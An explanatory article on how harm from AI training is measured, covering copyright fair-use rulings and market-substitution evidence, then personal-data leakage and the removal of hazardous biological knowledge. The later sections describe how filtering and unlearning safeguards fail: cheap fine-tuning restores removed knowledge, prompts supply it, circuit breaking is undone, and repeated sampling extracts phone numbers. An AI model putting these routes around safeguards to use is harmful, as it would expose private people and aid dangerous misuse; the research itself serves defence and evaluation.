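UpCodes, a searchable online database of building codes, published full copies of technical standards written by the organization ASTM. Lawmakers had made these standards part of the codes. Any text-matching measure would score the copies at or near 100%. In April an appeals court held that UpCodes would probably win on fair use. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), the court agreed with the trial judge that the effect on ASTM's market was "equivocal". The appeal was only about a preliminary injunction, so ASTM may still prove that it lost sales.

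In September the same court ruled against Ross Intelligence, whose search tool competed with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. Ross had trained the tool on material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law. But the tool answered users with passages from judges' opinions, which anyone may copy, and never displayed a headnote. Some law firms still switched from Westlaw to Ross, as Judge Montgomery-Reeves notes in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026). A comparison of Ross's answers with the headnotes would have found only phrases that Thomson Reuters's editors had taken from the opinions.

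### Trained writers against models

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested whether AI imitations of famous authors could compete with good human ones. They recruited 28 writers from leading US master's programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in passages of up to 450 words. For each author, the writers received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style and a detailed outline of a real passage whose content they had to cover. They had no time limit and earned $75 per passage.

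GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. For a second test, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books, leaving out the passages on which the task was based.

Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. To judge quality, they chose the better-written one. To judge style, they also saw the author's real passage and chose the closer imitation. The expert readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 people with college degrees. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage.

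| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |

The paper's headline results are odds ratios, which look more dramatic. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, its odds of winning are p/(1 − p) and the human passage's odds are the inverse. Dividing one by the other gives:

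*odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²*

For p = 74%, this is about 8.1, in line with the paper's 8.16. Someone who reads that the odds favoured AI eightfold might imagine that experts chose it eight times out of nine, when they chose it about three times out of four. (The percentages for prompted models in the table come from applying the formula in reverse.)

The difference between the two columns doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the first covers three models and 50 authors and the second covers one model and 30 authors. When Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the same authors in both tests, fine-tuning raised the AI's share of choices by a median of 34 percentage points for style and 13 for quality.

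Readers made 4,320 judgments in the fine-tuning test, but of only 30 AI passages, one per author, and extra readers can't make up for a small number of texts. A few unusually strong passages can't explain the result, though, because the AI won more than half of its comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors on style and for 28 on quality. General readers barely agreed with one another about quality, with an agreement score of 0.12 out of a possible 1. Their 70% preference for the AI text therefore reflects mixed tastes that lean towards it, rather than a consensus that it is better.

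#### Overlap with the real books

The fine-tuned passages had ROUGE-L scores between 0.16 and 0.23 against the authors' originals. For two 400-word texts, a score of 0.2 means about 80 shared words in the same order, many of them words like "the" and "and". CopyBench counted a passage as copied only if it scored above 0.8. The human imitators' scores would be a useful baseline, since the imitators were covering the same content.

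So the readers weren't simply admiring recited text. But 30 passages are weak evidence of what these models could recite if someone tried to make them. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues got a GPT-4o fine-tuned in a very similar way to reproduce long runs of text from published books. Also, the outlines came from real passages, so an imitation could follow the events of a scene closely and still score 0.2.

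#### The cost of a draft

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on one author and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The writers in the experiment would charge about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, so Chakrabarty and colleagues put the saving at 99.7%.

However, the $25,000 buys a finished novel, while the $81 buys raw text that they acknowledge a person would have to steer and edit into a book. If that takes 300 hours at $30 an hour, the total is $9,081 and the saving is 64%. That is still large, but it depends almost entirely on the price of human labour rather than the cost of computing.

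### Why a preference isn't a lost sale

The experiment compared AI passages with imitations by less famous writers, not with Margaret Atwood's own work, so it can't show that readers would give up her work for AI output. Its results are more relevant to writers whom a publisher might hire to write in an established style.

Readers also didn't know which passages came from a machine. Many people buy a novel because of who wrote it, and some would refuse one they knew a model had written. The same limitation applies to a blind quiz by the *New York Times*, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues call the effect of disclosure an open question, and say a low price might attract buyers even to a book labelled as AI-written.

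A 450-word passage can't show whether a reader would finish a 400-page book. Readers also had to pick one of the two passages, while a bookshop customer can buy both books or neither. If AI novels mostly attract people who would otherwise have watched television, human authors lose few sales, however much readers enjoy the AI novels.

The models in this experiment are now old, and current ones probably write better with prompting alone. If so, the evidence about quality would be stronger, but these gaps would remain.

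### What would measure substitution

The most direct measure is the diversion ratio, the share of an AI product's buyers who would otherwise have bought the human one. Researchers can estimate it by asking buyers for their second choice, or by hiding the AI product from a random half of an online shop's customers and recording what they buy instead.

Even a high diversion ratio can be hard to see in one author's sales. Suppose AI-written romances sell 100,000 copies and 30% of the buyers would otherwise have bought a romance by a person. Human authors lose 30,000 sales. If there are 10,000 human-written romances on the market, the average loss is three copies per book, which no author could distinguish from an ordinary bad month.

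Another method compares people before and after they start using an AI service, with non-users as a control:

*effect = change among adopters − change among non-adopters*

If ChatGPT adopters' monthly visits to a news site fall from 20 to 18 while non-adopters' visits fall from 15 to 14, the estimated effect is a loss of one monthly visit per adopter. Comparing adopters only with their own earlier visits would give a loss of two. The estimate assumes that both groups' visits would have changed by the same amount without ChatGPT. But a student who adopts ChatGPT at the start of a course may begin reading more news at the same time, which would hide a real loss.

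Counting copies sold can also miss harm from lower prices. If an author sells 1,000 copies at $10 and has to cut the price to $8 to keep those buyers, revenue falls by a fifth while the number of copies sold stays the same.

Finally, owners can lose licence fees. The book authors suing OpenAI make this argument in Nelson's *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law* (2026), which counts more than 120 publicly disclosed licences between content owners and AI companies. It puts the industry's spending on book licences and compensation for past training at well over $1 billion. These payments show that a market exists, but a missing fee is a legal loss only if the developer needed permission, which is what a fair use ruling decides. Courts try to avoid this circular reasoning by counting only fees from markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop.

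### Traffic to the news publishers' websites

The fullest public argument about substitution is in the news cases against OpenAI, though PPC Land reports that traffic figures and revenue comparisons are blacked out in both sides' filings. Avi Goldfarb, an economist hired by OpenAI, used data on individuals to test whether adopting ChatGPT changed how often they visited the publishers' sites. He found no effect for the *Times*, the Daily News group or Ziff Davis. He had too little individual data for *The Intercept* and the Center for Investigative Reporting, so he analysed their overall traffic and again found no effect.

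The publishers' experts criticized his analysis. OpenAI doesn't explain their criticisms in its brief, but says they offered no data analysis showing that ChatGPT had reduced traffic. That is a weakness, since the publishers allege that they lost visits and have their own traffic records.

Finding no effect is most informative when the margin of error is small, but the public brief doesn't include one. If Goldfarb's method could detect only changes above 5%, a site with 100 million visits a year could lose nearly five million of them undetected.

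OpenAI argues that demand for today's news doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT knows the contents of an article from 1976. That seems right, but it also means that a newspaper's overall traffic is a poor measure of harm to its old articles. If archive pages bring in 2% of the newspaper's visits and ChatGPT cuts those by a quarter, total traffic falls by 0.5%, and a busy week of news could easily hide that drop.

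A study that compares ChatGPT users with non-users also misses the readers newspapers lose to other websites. The newspapers say ChatGPT has led to a "proliferation" of knock-off news sites that take their traffic and revenue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newspapers Demand OpenAI Disclose ChatGPT Use For ‘Pink Slime’* (2025). Someone who reads such a site instead of the *Daily News* may never have used ChatGPT. The loss would affect users and non-users alike, so subtracting one group's change from the other's would remove it.

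OpenAI also points to the publishers' finances. The *Times* passed 12 million subscribers in 2025 and aims for 15 million by the end of 2027, and Ziff Davis's revenue grew by 3.5% in 2025. These figures are weaker evidence than Goldfarb's study because there is no control group to show whether the publishers would have grown more without competition from AI.

If the publishers proved a drop in visits, OpenAI would answer that the loss doesn't count when people stayed away because ChatGPT had told them a fact. In the Google Books case, the appeals court for New York held that copyright doesn't protect an owner from sales lost because a search result supplied a historical fact. To meet this objection, a traffic study would have to separate readers who wanted the article's wording from those who only wanted to know what happened, which can't be done from a record of visits.

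The two sides in the OpenAI litigation disagree about who has to produce the evidence. Nelson relies on a 2024 appeals ruling against the Internet Archive, an online library. Under that ruling, the party claiming fair use has to show that its use doesn't compete in the relevant market, and copyright owners may rely on logical inference without measuring their losses.

### Ross and the evidence of a competitor

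In the Ross case, the court used text comparison and market evidence for separate purposes. Ross had hired LegalEase to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several good and bad answers taken from judicial opinions. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared 2,830 headnotes with the memo questions and with the opinions the headnotes summarized. For 2,243 headnotes, the question was so close to the headnote and so far from the opinion that he thought no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. The opinion served as a baseline for how similar a question would be if its writer had worked from the public source.

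That comparison proved that Ross had copied, but didn't settle whether the copying was fair. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz explains that Bibas counted the third factor, the amount taken, in Ross's favour because users never saw the headnotes. But he decided the fourth factor against Ross because the company "meant to compete with Westlaw by developing a market substitute". He also found harm to a potential market for AI training data, and held that it didn't matter whether Thomson Reuters had used that data for its own search tools. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, the legal scholar Matthew Sag (2025) criticizes the decision for barely engaging with the case law, but concedes that its view of market harm may be reasonable on these facts.

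The evidence that Ross competed with Westlaw was unusually clear. Ross's advertisements compared its product directly with Westlaw, and its executives hoped the product would replace it. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2026) reports that Ross conceded at the appeal hearing in June 2026 that the two products were the same to a user "at some level".

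Briefs in the Ross appeal differed on which market mattered. Ross took nothing from the market for headnotes as texts, because nobody could read headnotes on Ross, but it was trying to take Westlaw's customers in the market for legal research platforms. The choice of market can therefore decide the result before anyone measures lost subscriptions.

The Third Circuit affirmed Bibas's ruling on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves held that Ross's use was not fair because Ross had aimed to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the decision the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

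The reach of the Ross ruling is uncertain, since the court stressed that Ross's tool was not generative. Rights holders think the reasoning also applies to generative AI, as the title of Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) indicates. But a chatbot does thousands of things besides compete with any one plaintiff, and it would be hard to argue that ChatGPT competes with *A Game of Thrones* the way Ross competed with Westlaw.

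### Bartz and Kadrey

The two California rulings of June 2025 concerned chatbots. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called the training of Claude on books "spectacularly" transformative. He treated how Anthropic had obtained them as a separate use. The company had bought and scanned millions of printed books, and had also taken at least five million books from Library Genesis and two million from another pirate library. Alsup described such piracy as "inherently, irredeemably infringing".

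On market harm, Alsup saw no difference in principle between training a model and teaching schoolchildren to write. Both can lead to competing books, but on this view copyright law isn't meant to prevent that competition, so measuring it would be pointless.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria took almost the opposite view of the law but reached the same result. He wrote that "indirect substitution is still substitution". An AI-written romance that someone buys instead of a human-written one has replaced it, even if the two books share no sentences. He thought a model's ability to produce millions of competing works could make training unlawful "in most cases". But Meta won because the writers suing it had offered no meaningful evidence that AI-written works were replacing their books in the market.

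Chakrabarty and colleagues summarize what Chhabria would expect future plaintiffs to show:

- whether the model can produce competing books, now or soon
- which markets the plaintiffs' books are in, and whether AI books compete there
- how much the competition affects sales, and whether the effect is growing
- how the threat would differ if developers could not copy the plaintiffs' books

The researchers believe their experiment bears on all four points. It provides good evidence on the first and suggestive evidence on the second, but contains no sales data for the third.

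The last point is the hardest to measure. It requires a comparison like Hubble's, but of how models trained with and without the books affect sales. The closest evidence from the experiment is the 13-point gain in quality after fine-tuning. But GPT-4o may already have been trained on many of those books, so the gain measures the effect of concentrated extra training rather than the difference between copying the books and never copying them.

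The authors suing OpenAI have a related difficulty. Nelson stresses OpenAI's admission that it could have built a working language model without their books, and argues that it therefore had no justification for copying them. But if the model would write competing novels almost as well without those books, then copying them caused little of the competition. The authors need to show that their books were unnecessary for a chatbot in general but important for its ability to write fiction. Both can be true, and Nelson argues that the models can write marketable books because they trained on high-quality prose like the plaintiffs'. A court would want an experiment that measures how much that training improved the models' fiction.

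Chhabria also guessed that AI output would harm famous authors with loyal readers less than it would harm newcomers. The readers' preference for imitations of prize-winning authors casts some doubt on that. But those readers didn't know who had written what, so the experiment couldn't test whether loyalty to a famous author might protect that author.

### The case for counting dilution

Market dilution is harm from a large number of works that compete with the originals without copying them. The U.S. Copyright Office endorsed the idea in its 2025 report on AI training, while calling it "uncharted territory". The Office relies on the wording of the fourth fair use factor, which refers to the effect on the "potential market for or value of" a work and doesn't limit this to the effect of copies. Its main concern is the speed and scale at which AI can produce competing works. The Office expects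 that if thousands of AI-generated romances go on sale, fewer people will buy the human-written romances used in training, and readers will have more trouble finding them. It also counts harm from outputs that resemble the originals only in style.

Copyright exists to give people an incentive to write, and rights holders also argue that a novelist loses the same income whether a sale goes to a pirated copy or to the output of a machine trained on the novel. Nelson says AI-generated books already make up a substantial part of new titles and compete at the highest levels of sales, though the numbers are redacted. The share of new titles alone would be weak evidence, since books that nobody buys take no sales from others, but the brief's claim about bestsellers would be much stronger evidence if the figures support it. In the Ross appeal, a brief from the AI Coalition for Data Integrity and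 others called dilution a "recognized and compelling" harm.

An obvious objection to treating market dilution as harm is that a thousand people could read Barbara Cartland and then write competing romances without owing her anything. Chakrabarty and colleagues answer that people read whereas AI systems copy. This explains why an AI company needs a fair use defence and a human novelist doesn't, but not why competition should count as harmful when it comes from AI and healthy when it comes from people. To justify that distinction, supporters of dilution have to rely on the scale of AI output, an argument that sales data could test.

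### The case against

On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department urged the court in New York to hold that training language models on written works is fair use. The brief is only advisory, but it appears to be the US government's first in these cases, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). It puts the department at odds with the Copyright Office. The brief calls Chhabria's treatment of the fourth factor "deeply flawed", as IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026) reports.

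*United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) summarizes two legal arguments. The first is that the Supreme Court's Warhol decision requires courts to judge each use of a work separately, and because training and producing outputs are different uses, harm from outputs is irrelevant to the analysis of training. The second is that a new work in the same genre that isn't substantially similar to the original doesn't cause the kind of harm that copyright law addresses.

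The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that if training required licences, perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford them, and most of the money would go to established media companies with big archives. It adds that small publishers would lose cheap tools that help them compete. The department also argues that making AI development harder would threaten national security.

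In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, Sag (2026) thinks the Justice Department "mostly gets it right" and highlights its separation of training from outputs. If the outputs don't infringe, no one can sue over them, and if courts also ignore them when judging training, no court ever considers the harm from dilution. Opponents of the dilution theory think this is the correct result because they regard dilution as ordinary competition. Rights holders reply that companies copy books in order to produce outputs, so courts can't judge the copying separately from the outputs.

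OpenAI makes a narrower argument that suits news. It says ChatGPT is designed to give readers facts rather than the publishers' sentences, and that Google Books requires a "meaningful or significant" effect on the market for protected expression. OpenAI can't answer a novelist in quite the same way, because people don't read romances for facts. But if only harm to the market for protected expression counts, most dilution of the market for novels would be excluded too.

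Better data can't resolve the dispute over market dilution. Alsup and the Justice Department would reject the theory even if a perfect study showed that AI books had halved human authors' sales, while Chhabria and the Copyright Office could consider such a study decisive.

### Consent, credit and livelihood

Some objections to AI training don't depend on the fourth factor. An author whose sales never change may still feel wronged because a company copied her books without asking. Thomson Reuters argued that Ross acted in bad faith by getting its material through LegalEase after Thomson Reuters had expressly refused it a licence (Stevens & Lee, *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*, 2026). Paying for a copy doesn't fully answer the complaint, because an author who sells someone an ebook hasn't agreed to a machine that imitates her.

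Crediting the original novelist is difficult. A leading AI detector flagged only 3% of the passages from fine-tuned models, so a reader who enjoyed one would not know that the model had been trained on a particular novelist's complete works. Naming the novelist would be more honest, but it would also help sell the imitation, and she might prefer not to be associated with it.

A measure of total harm doesn't show who bears it. The Justice Department gives the example of a writer who illustrates an article with an AI image instead of paying a photographer or buying a licence. In a study of the whole market, the writer's saving could cancel out the photographer's loss. Whether that is fair depends on what people think they owe to those whose work made the tool possible. The photographer would be no better off if the developer had trained the tool entirely on licensed pictures.

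Harm to new writers is the hardest to measure. Chhabria worried that AI books might keep "the next Agatha Christie" from getting noticed or selling enough to keep writing. A new writer has no earlier sales to compare with, and if she gave up, there would be no way to count the books she would otherwise have written.

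## Leaked personal data and hazardous knowledge

When a chatbot reveals a patient's HIV status or explains how to do something dangerous, the harm comes from someone learning the information rather than from lost sales. Evidence about markets, which matters so much in fair use cases, therefore doesn't help measure this harm. Researchers have still borrowed many of their methods from studies of copied text, with mixed success.

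Minimum match lengths work poorly for detecting leaked personal data. Studies of copied books usually count only runs of at least 50 tokens or 100 words, because shorter runs are often coincidences and copyright rarely protects them. Those tests would miss a phone number, which has about ten digits. But ten digits can form ten billion different numbers, so a model that writes the right one after someone's name almost certainly didn't do so by chance. Even a match this short can do harm, because it reveals the person's whole number.

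A diagnosis can be a single word that is easy to guess. If one patient in eight has depression, a model that attributes depression to every patient will be right one time in eight without having memorized anything. A measure of leakage therefore has to account for how hard the fact was to guess and whether the output connects it to a particular person.

### Subtracting what anyone could guess

In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much guessing inflates the figures for leaks. They used mGPT, a family of multilingual models trained on a public web collection, and web pages in 32 languages that gave a person's name, email address and phone number. They gave each model the 100 tokens before an email address or phone number and checked whether its most likely continuation contained the right one.

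The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, produced 527 of the email addresses (1.08%) and 118 of the phone numbers (0.23%). Luo and colleagues then measured how much of each answer the prompt had given away:

*overlap = length of the longest string shared by prompt and answer / length of the answer*

A prompt that mentions Maria Lindqvist, for example, already contains most of "maria.lindqvist@gmail.com". The average overlap between the prompt and the address was 0.90 for addresses the model got right and 0.50 for the rest. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. The high overlap was often due to a fax number in the prompt that differed from the phone number by only a digit or two. Among addresses with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate was almost zero. The model also correctly produced contact details that weren't in its training data, as long as the overlap was high.

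Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimated the risk. The results for unseen contact details support this, but the overlap limit probably also excludes some real leaks, because a model may have memorized Maria Lindqvist's address even if it could have guessed it. The success rates are also based on one continuation per prompt, so they don't reliably count an address that the model would give one time in ten. Comparing the results with those for similar people outside the training data avoids discarding the guessable cases, much as Hubble's control models did for the invented biographies.

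Researchers also need to check that a leaked detail is real, because a model can write a correctly formatted email address that belongs to nobody. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) checks outputs against 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers from the published emails of the energy company Enron, all of which occur in the models' training data.

A real contact detail may not be private. When Luo and colleagues asked mGPT to list personal contact details, many of the email addresses it wrote were generic ones beginning with "info@" or "service@". But a count of leaks should not exclude every detail that has appeared online. Someone who puts a phone number on a sports club's web page expects members to see it, and may not want a chatbot to give it to anyone who types their name.

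### A model trained on clinical notes

Medical records show why it matters what the asker already knows. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of US family practices. They then had it write notes about particular patients, giving it different amounts of information about them.

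The test used 400 patients for each of six sensitive diagnoses, 200 in the training data and 200 outside it. Half of each group had the diagnosis. The groups were similar in age, sex and number of notes. GPT-5 judged whether each generated note revealed the diagnosis, including in paraphrase or through symptoms and medication.

The table gives the chance that the results rank a patient with the diagnosis above one without it. Guessing would score 0.5. The first two columns cover patients in the training data. The last column shows how much higher the score was for these patients than for similar patients outside the training data, averaged over all six diagnoses.

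| What the asker knows | Abortion | HIV | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public details such as age and occupation | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| The same, with the patient's name | 0.61 | 0.55 | +0.02 |
| The same, with some medications | 0.62 | 0.67 | +0.02 |
| Name, birth date and details of the last appointment | 0.91 | 0.82 | +0.22 |

The appointment details were the date, the doctor's name and the location, all of which a relative could read on a reminder card. For HIV, the model's score was 0.32 lower for patients outside the training data than for those in it, or about 0.50. Nearly all of the model's ability to identify patients with HIV came from having trained on their notes.

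When the model generated a note from appointment details and the note said the patient had had an abortion, this was true 98% of the time. But about half of the test patients had had one, compared with 7.7% of patients in the training data. If the model made errors at the same rates among all the patients in the training data, about 80% of its disclosures would be correct. That would still be a serious leak, and the other 20% would be false claims about real people. These figures also exclude generated notes that didn't mention the diagnosis, which made up about two thirds of the notes for abortion and HIV.

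Word matching was less useful for measuring leakage. With the appointment details, 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's real notes. However, 36% of the copied tokens were template text, such as lists of symptoms the patient didn't have, and some copied passages occurred in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. An overlap score counts all this text as leakage but doesn't detect a diagnosis that the model reveals in new words.

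Ronaghi and colleagues designed the experiment to study serious leaks, so its rates don't apply to medical models in general. They left names in the notes, limited the training data to patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, and tested the model without chatbot training.

### How an average can hide a leak

An average leak rate can hide the risk to individuals. Suppose a model reveals the full record of one patient out of 1,000. If the hospital adds 9,000 patients whose records the model doesn't memorize, the leak rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, but the first patient is no safer. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) makes this objection and illustrates it with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures. At a false accusation rate of 0.1%, a membership test detected 4% of the training images overall, but it detected the most vulnerable image in 99.9%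 of the training runs that included it.

*ImpMIA* (2025) warns that an attack can reliably expose a few people and still have an unremarkable overall score. If it identifies 5% of the people in the training data with certainty and guesses about the rest, the chance that it ranks a person in the data above an outsider is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, close to the 0.5 it would get by guessing about everyone.

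This makes it hard to interpret one result from Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*. They trained a small model on the coded hospital records of 228,508 patients and added a random label, A or B, to the end of each record. Nothing in a patient's history could predict the label, so it worked like the canaries described earlier. The model scored 0.549 at recovering the labels for patients in the training data and 0.500 for others.

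The score compares patients labelled A with patients labelled B, and the model ranks a pair correctly if it has memorized either label. A score of 0.549 could therefore mean that the model had fully memorized the labels of about 5% of patients, or that it slightly favoured the right label for many of them. A second measure, of how strongly the model preferred each patient's own label, suggests slight preferences. Near-perfect recall scored about 1 on this measure, so full memorization of 5% of the labels would have given an average of about 0.05, but the average was 0.008.

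Stibbe and colleagues also tested whether the model would reveal a depression diagnosis. For each patient with the diagnosis, they gave the model just enough of the record to identify the patient uniquely. Depression appeared in 16.4% of the continuations for patients in the training data and 16.8% for patients outside it, so the comparison showed no sign of a leak. The test may have missed some memorization, because the diagnosis sometimes comes later in the record than the model's continuation reached.

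Several differences probably explain the contrast with the clinical notes. Stibbe's model had less than a hundredth as many parameters, and it trained on sequences of medical codes rather than notes with names and appointment details.

Averages can also hide differences between groups of patients. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, therefore pay particular attention to vulnerable subgroups.

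### Many attempts without an answer to check against

The formula for repeated attempts works for personal data too. *PrivacyGuard* (2025) applies it to passages from 10,000 Enron emails, using the same 50-token test that is used for books.

Someone looking for a secret usually can't tell when an attempt has succeeded. Suppose a model gives a woman's real phone number 1% of the time. In 1,000 attempts, the number will probably appear about ten times. If the other answers are all different, the repeated number stands out. But if the model gives one wrong number 5% of the time, that number will appear about 50 times, and the asker will probably choose it instead. An audit should therefore report the true answer's probability and also its rank among the model's answers, which is similar to what canary exposure measures.

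### Why word overlap fails for hazardous knowledge

Copyright doesn't protect facts, so a chatbot that explains an article's facts in its own words usually doesn't infringe. Hazardous knowledge is dangerous because of the facts themselves, so a paraphrase can be as dangerous as a copy even if it shares no phrase with its source. A conclusion that the model reaches by combining several harmless facts can be just as dangerous. Researchers therefore test for hazardous knowledge by asking the model questions and scoring its answers instead of searching its output for matching text.

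The main example is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether a model would lack dangerous biological knowledge if its developers removed the relevant text before training. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model's data was unfiltered, while the others' data excluded documents on dual-use biology, which has both legitimate and harmful applications.

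The filter first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. The stronger version removed every flagged document. The weaker version did the same in the main phase, but in a shorter final phase it passed flagged documents to a trained classifier, which kept about half of them in the training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice, so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

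#### Testing knowledge with harmless questions

O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a safe substitute for testing dangerous knowledge directly. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. A model could therefore score well above chance without knowing any biology.

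Two versions of the test were designed to stop models from picking the right answer using the options alone. One kept only the 868 questions that three other models had failed to answer that way. The other didn't show the model the options. It measured the probability the model assigned to each answer, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as the model's choice.

The filtered models scored about the same as guessing on the version of the test without visible options. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but still higher than models with the best safeguards added after training. Filtering caused no apparent loss of general knowledge or common sense. The test measures factual recall, so a high score wouldn't prove that a model could help someone carry out an attack.

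#### Further training and information in the prompt

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen topic.

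O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much training. They think a shortage of good text is a bigger obstacle than computing costs, and point out that WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. A later paper estimates that repeating the training would cost under $100 for someone who already had suitable text.

Filtering offered little protection when the information was in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, because filtering had removed the knowledge but not the ability to use information in the prompt. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, so the two safeguards worked better together, though no combination withstood both further training and information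 in the prompt.

The result matters most for chatbots that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues argue that such a chatbot may add little risk, since anyone who can find a document can read it without help. Their argument is more convincing for a single clear abstract than for a hundred difficult papers. A copied novel does the most market harm when it is as good as the original, but a chatbot's explanation of hazardous material is most dangerous when it gives people something they couldn't have got from the original.

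### Later filtering results

Removing whole documents also removes useful text, and it can leave dangerous sentences in documents that pass the filter. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Because their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving knowledge of biology.

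For the largest model, token filtering caused a "7000× compute slowdown" in medicine, compared with about 30× for document filtering. This means an unfiltered model could learn to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model with one seven-thousandth of the compute, not that the filtered model knew 7,000 times less. On two sets of medical exam questions, the two methods differed little because both brought scores close to chance.

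*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to store unwanted knowledge in a chosen part of a model and then delete that part. When the method was used to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the model lost less of its other knowledge than with filtering the training data. The method was also less affected by wrongly labelled documents.

Filtering was less durable in specialised biology models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Performance on viral proteins fell, and fell further in larger models, while performance on other proteins barely changed. But further training on the removed data restored performance on viral proteins, and this cost at most about $80 in computing, even for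 the largest model.

In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi reported in *DETER* that developers can make knowledge removed by filtering harder to restore. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then periodically used some of them during training to push the model away from predicting medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of further training to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

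Both numbers are tiny compared with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the experiments measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted the next token in medical papers. A model can get better at that by learning how such papers are written, before it learns much medicine. The models also differed greatly in size and in how much text they had trained on. A claim that a safeguard withstands a certain amount of training therefore means little unless we know which ability the researchers tried to restore.

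### Reciting a text and knowing its content

Filtering can't help with a model that already exists. Unlearning methods adjust a trained model so that it behaves as if certain texts had never been in its training data. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, test such methods in six ways:

- whether the model can still recite the text
- whether it can still answer questions about the content
- whether a membership test can tell that the text was in the training data
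- how much other knowledge the model has lost
- whether the method works for large amounts of text
- whether it works for several requests in a row

They fine-tuned one model on BBC news articles and another on the *Harry Potter* books, and trained control models on data that left out the texts to be forgotten. To test recitation, they gave each model the start of a passage and compared its continuation with the original. To test knowledge, they asked questions that GPT-4 had written about the texts. They scored both tests from 0 to 100 with ROUGE-L, which measures how much two texts share the same words in the same order.

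The table shows the results of one unlearning method for each collection.

| Model | Reciting | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the news articles | 58.4 | 63.9 |
| The same, after unlearning | 1.2 | 54.6 |
| Never trained on those articles | 20.8 | 33.1 |
| Trained on *Harry Potter* | 99.8 | 59.4 |
| The same, after unlearning | 18.0 | 55.7 |
| Never trained on the books | 14.3 | 28.9 |

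In both cases the model almost stopped reciting the text but could still answer most of the questions it had answered before. A news publisher might have no copyright complaint, because the model retains the facts but little of the wording. If the text were a patient's record or a dangerous procedure, the unlearning would have failed. A novel is harder to classify, because copyright can protect a detailed plot as well as the words.

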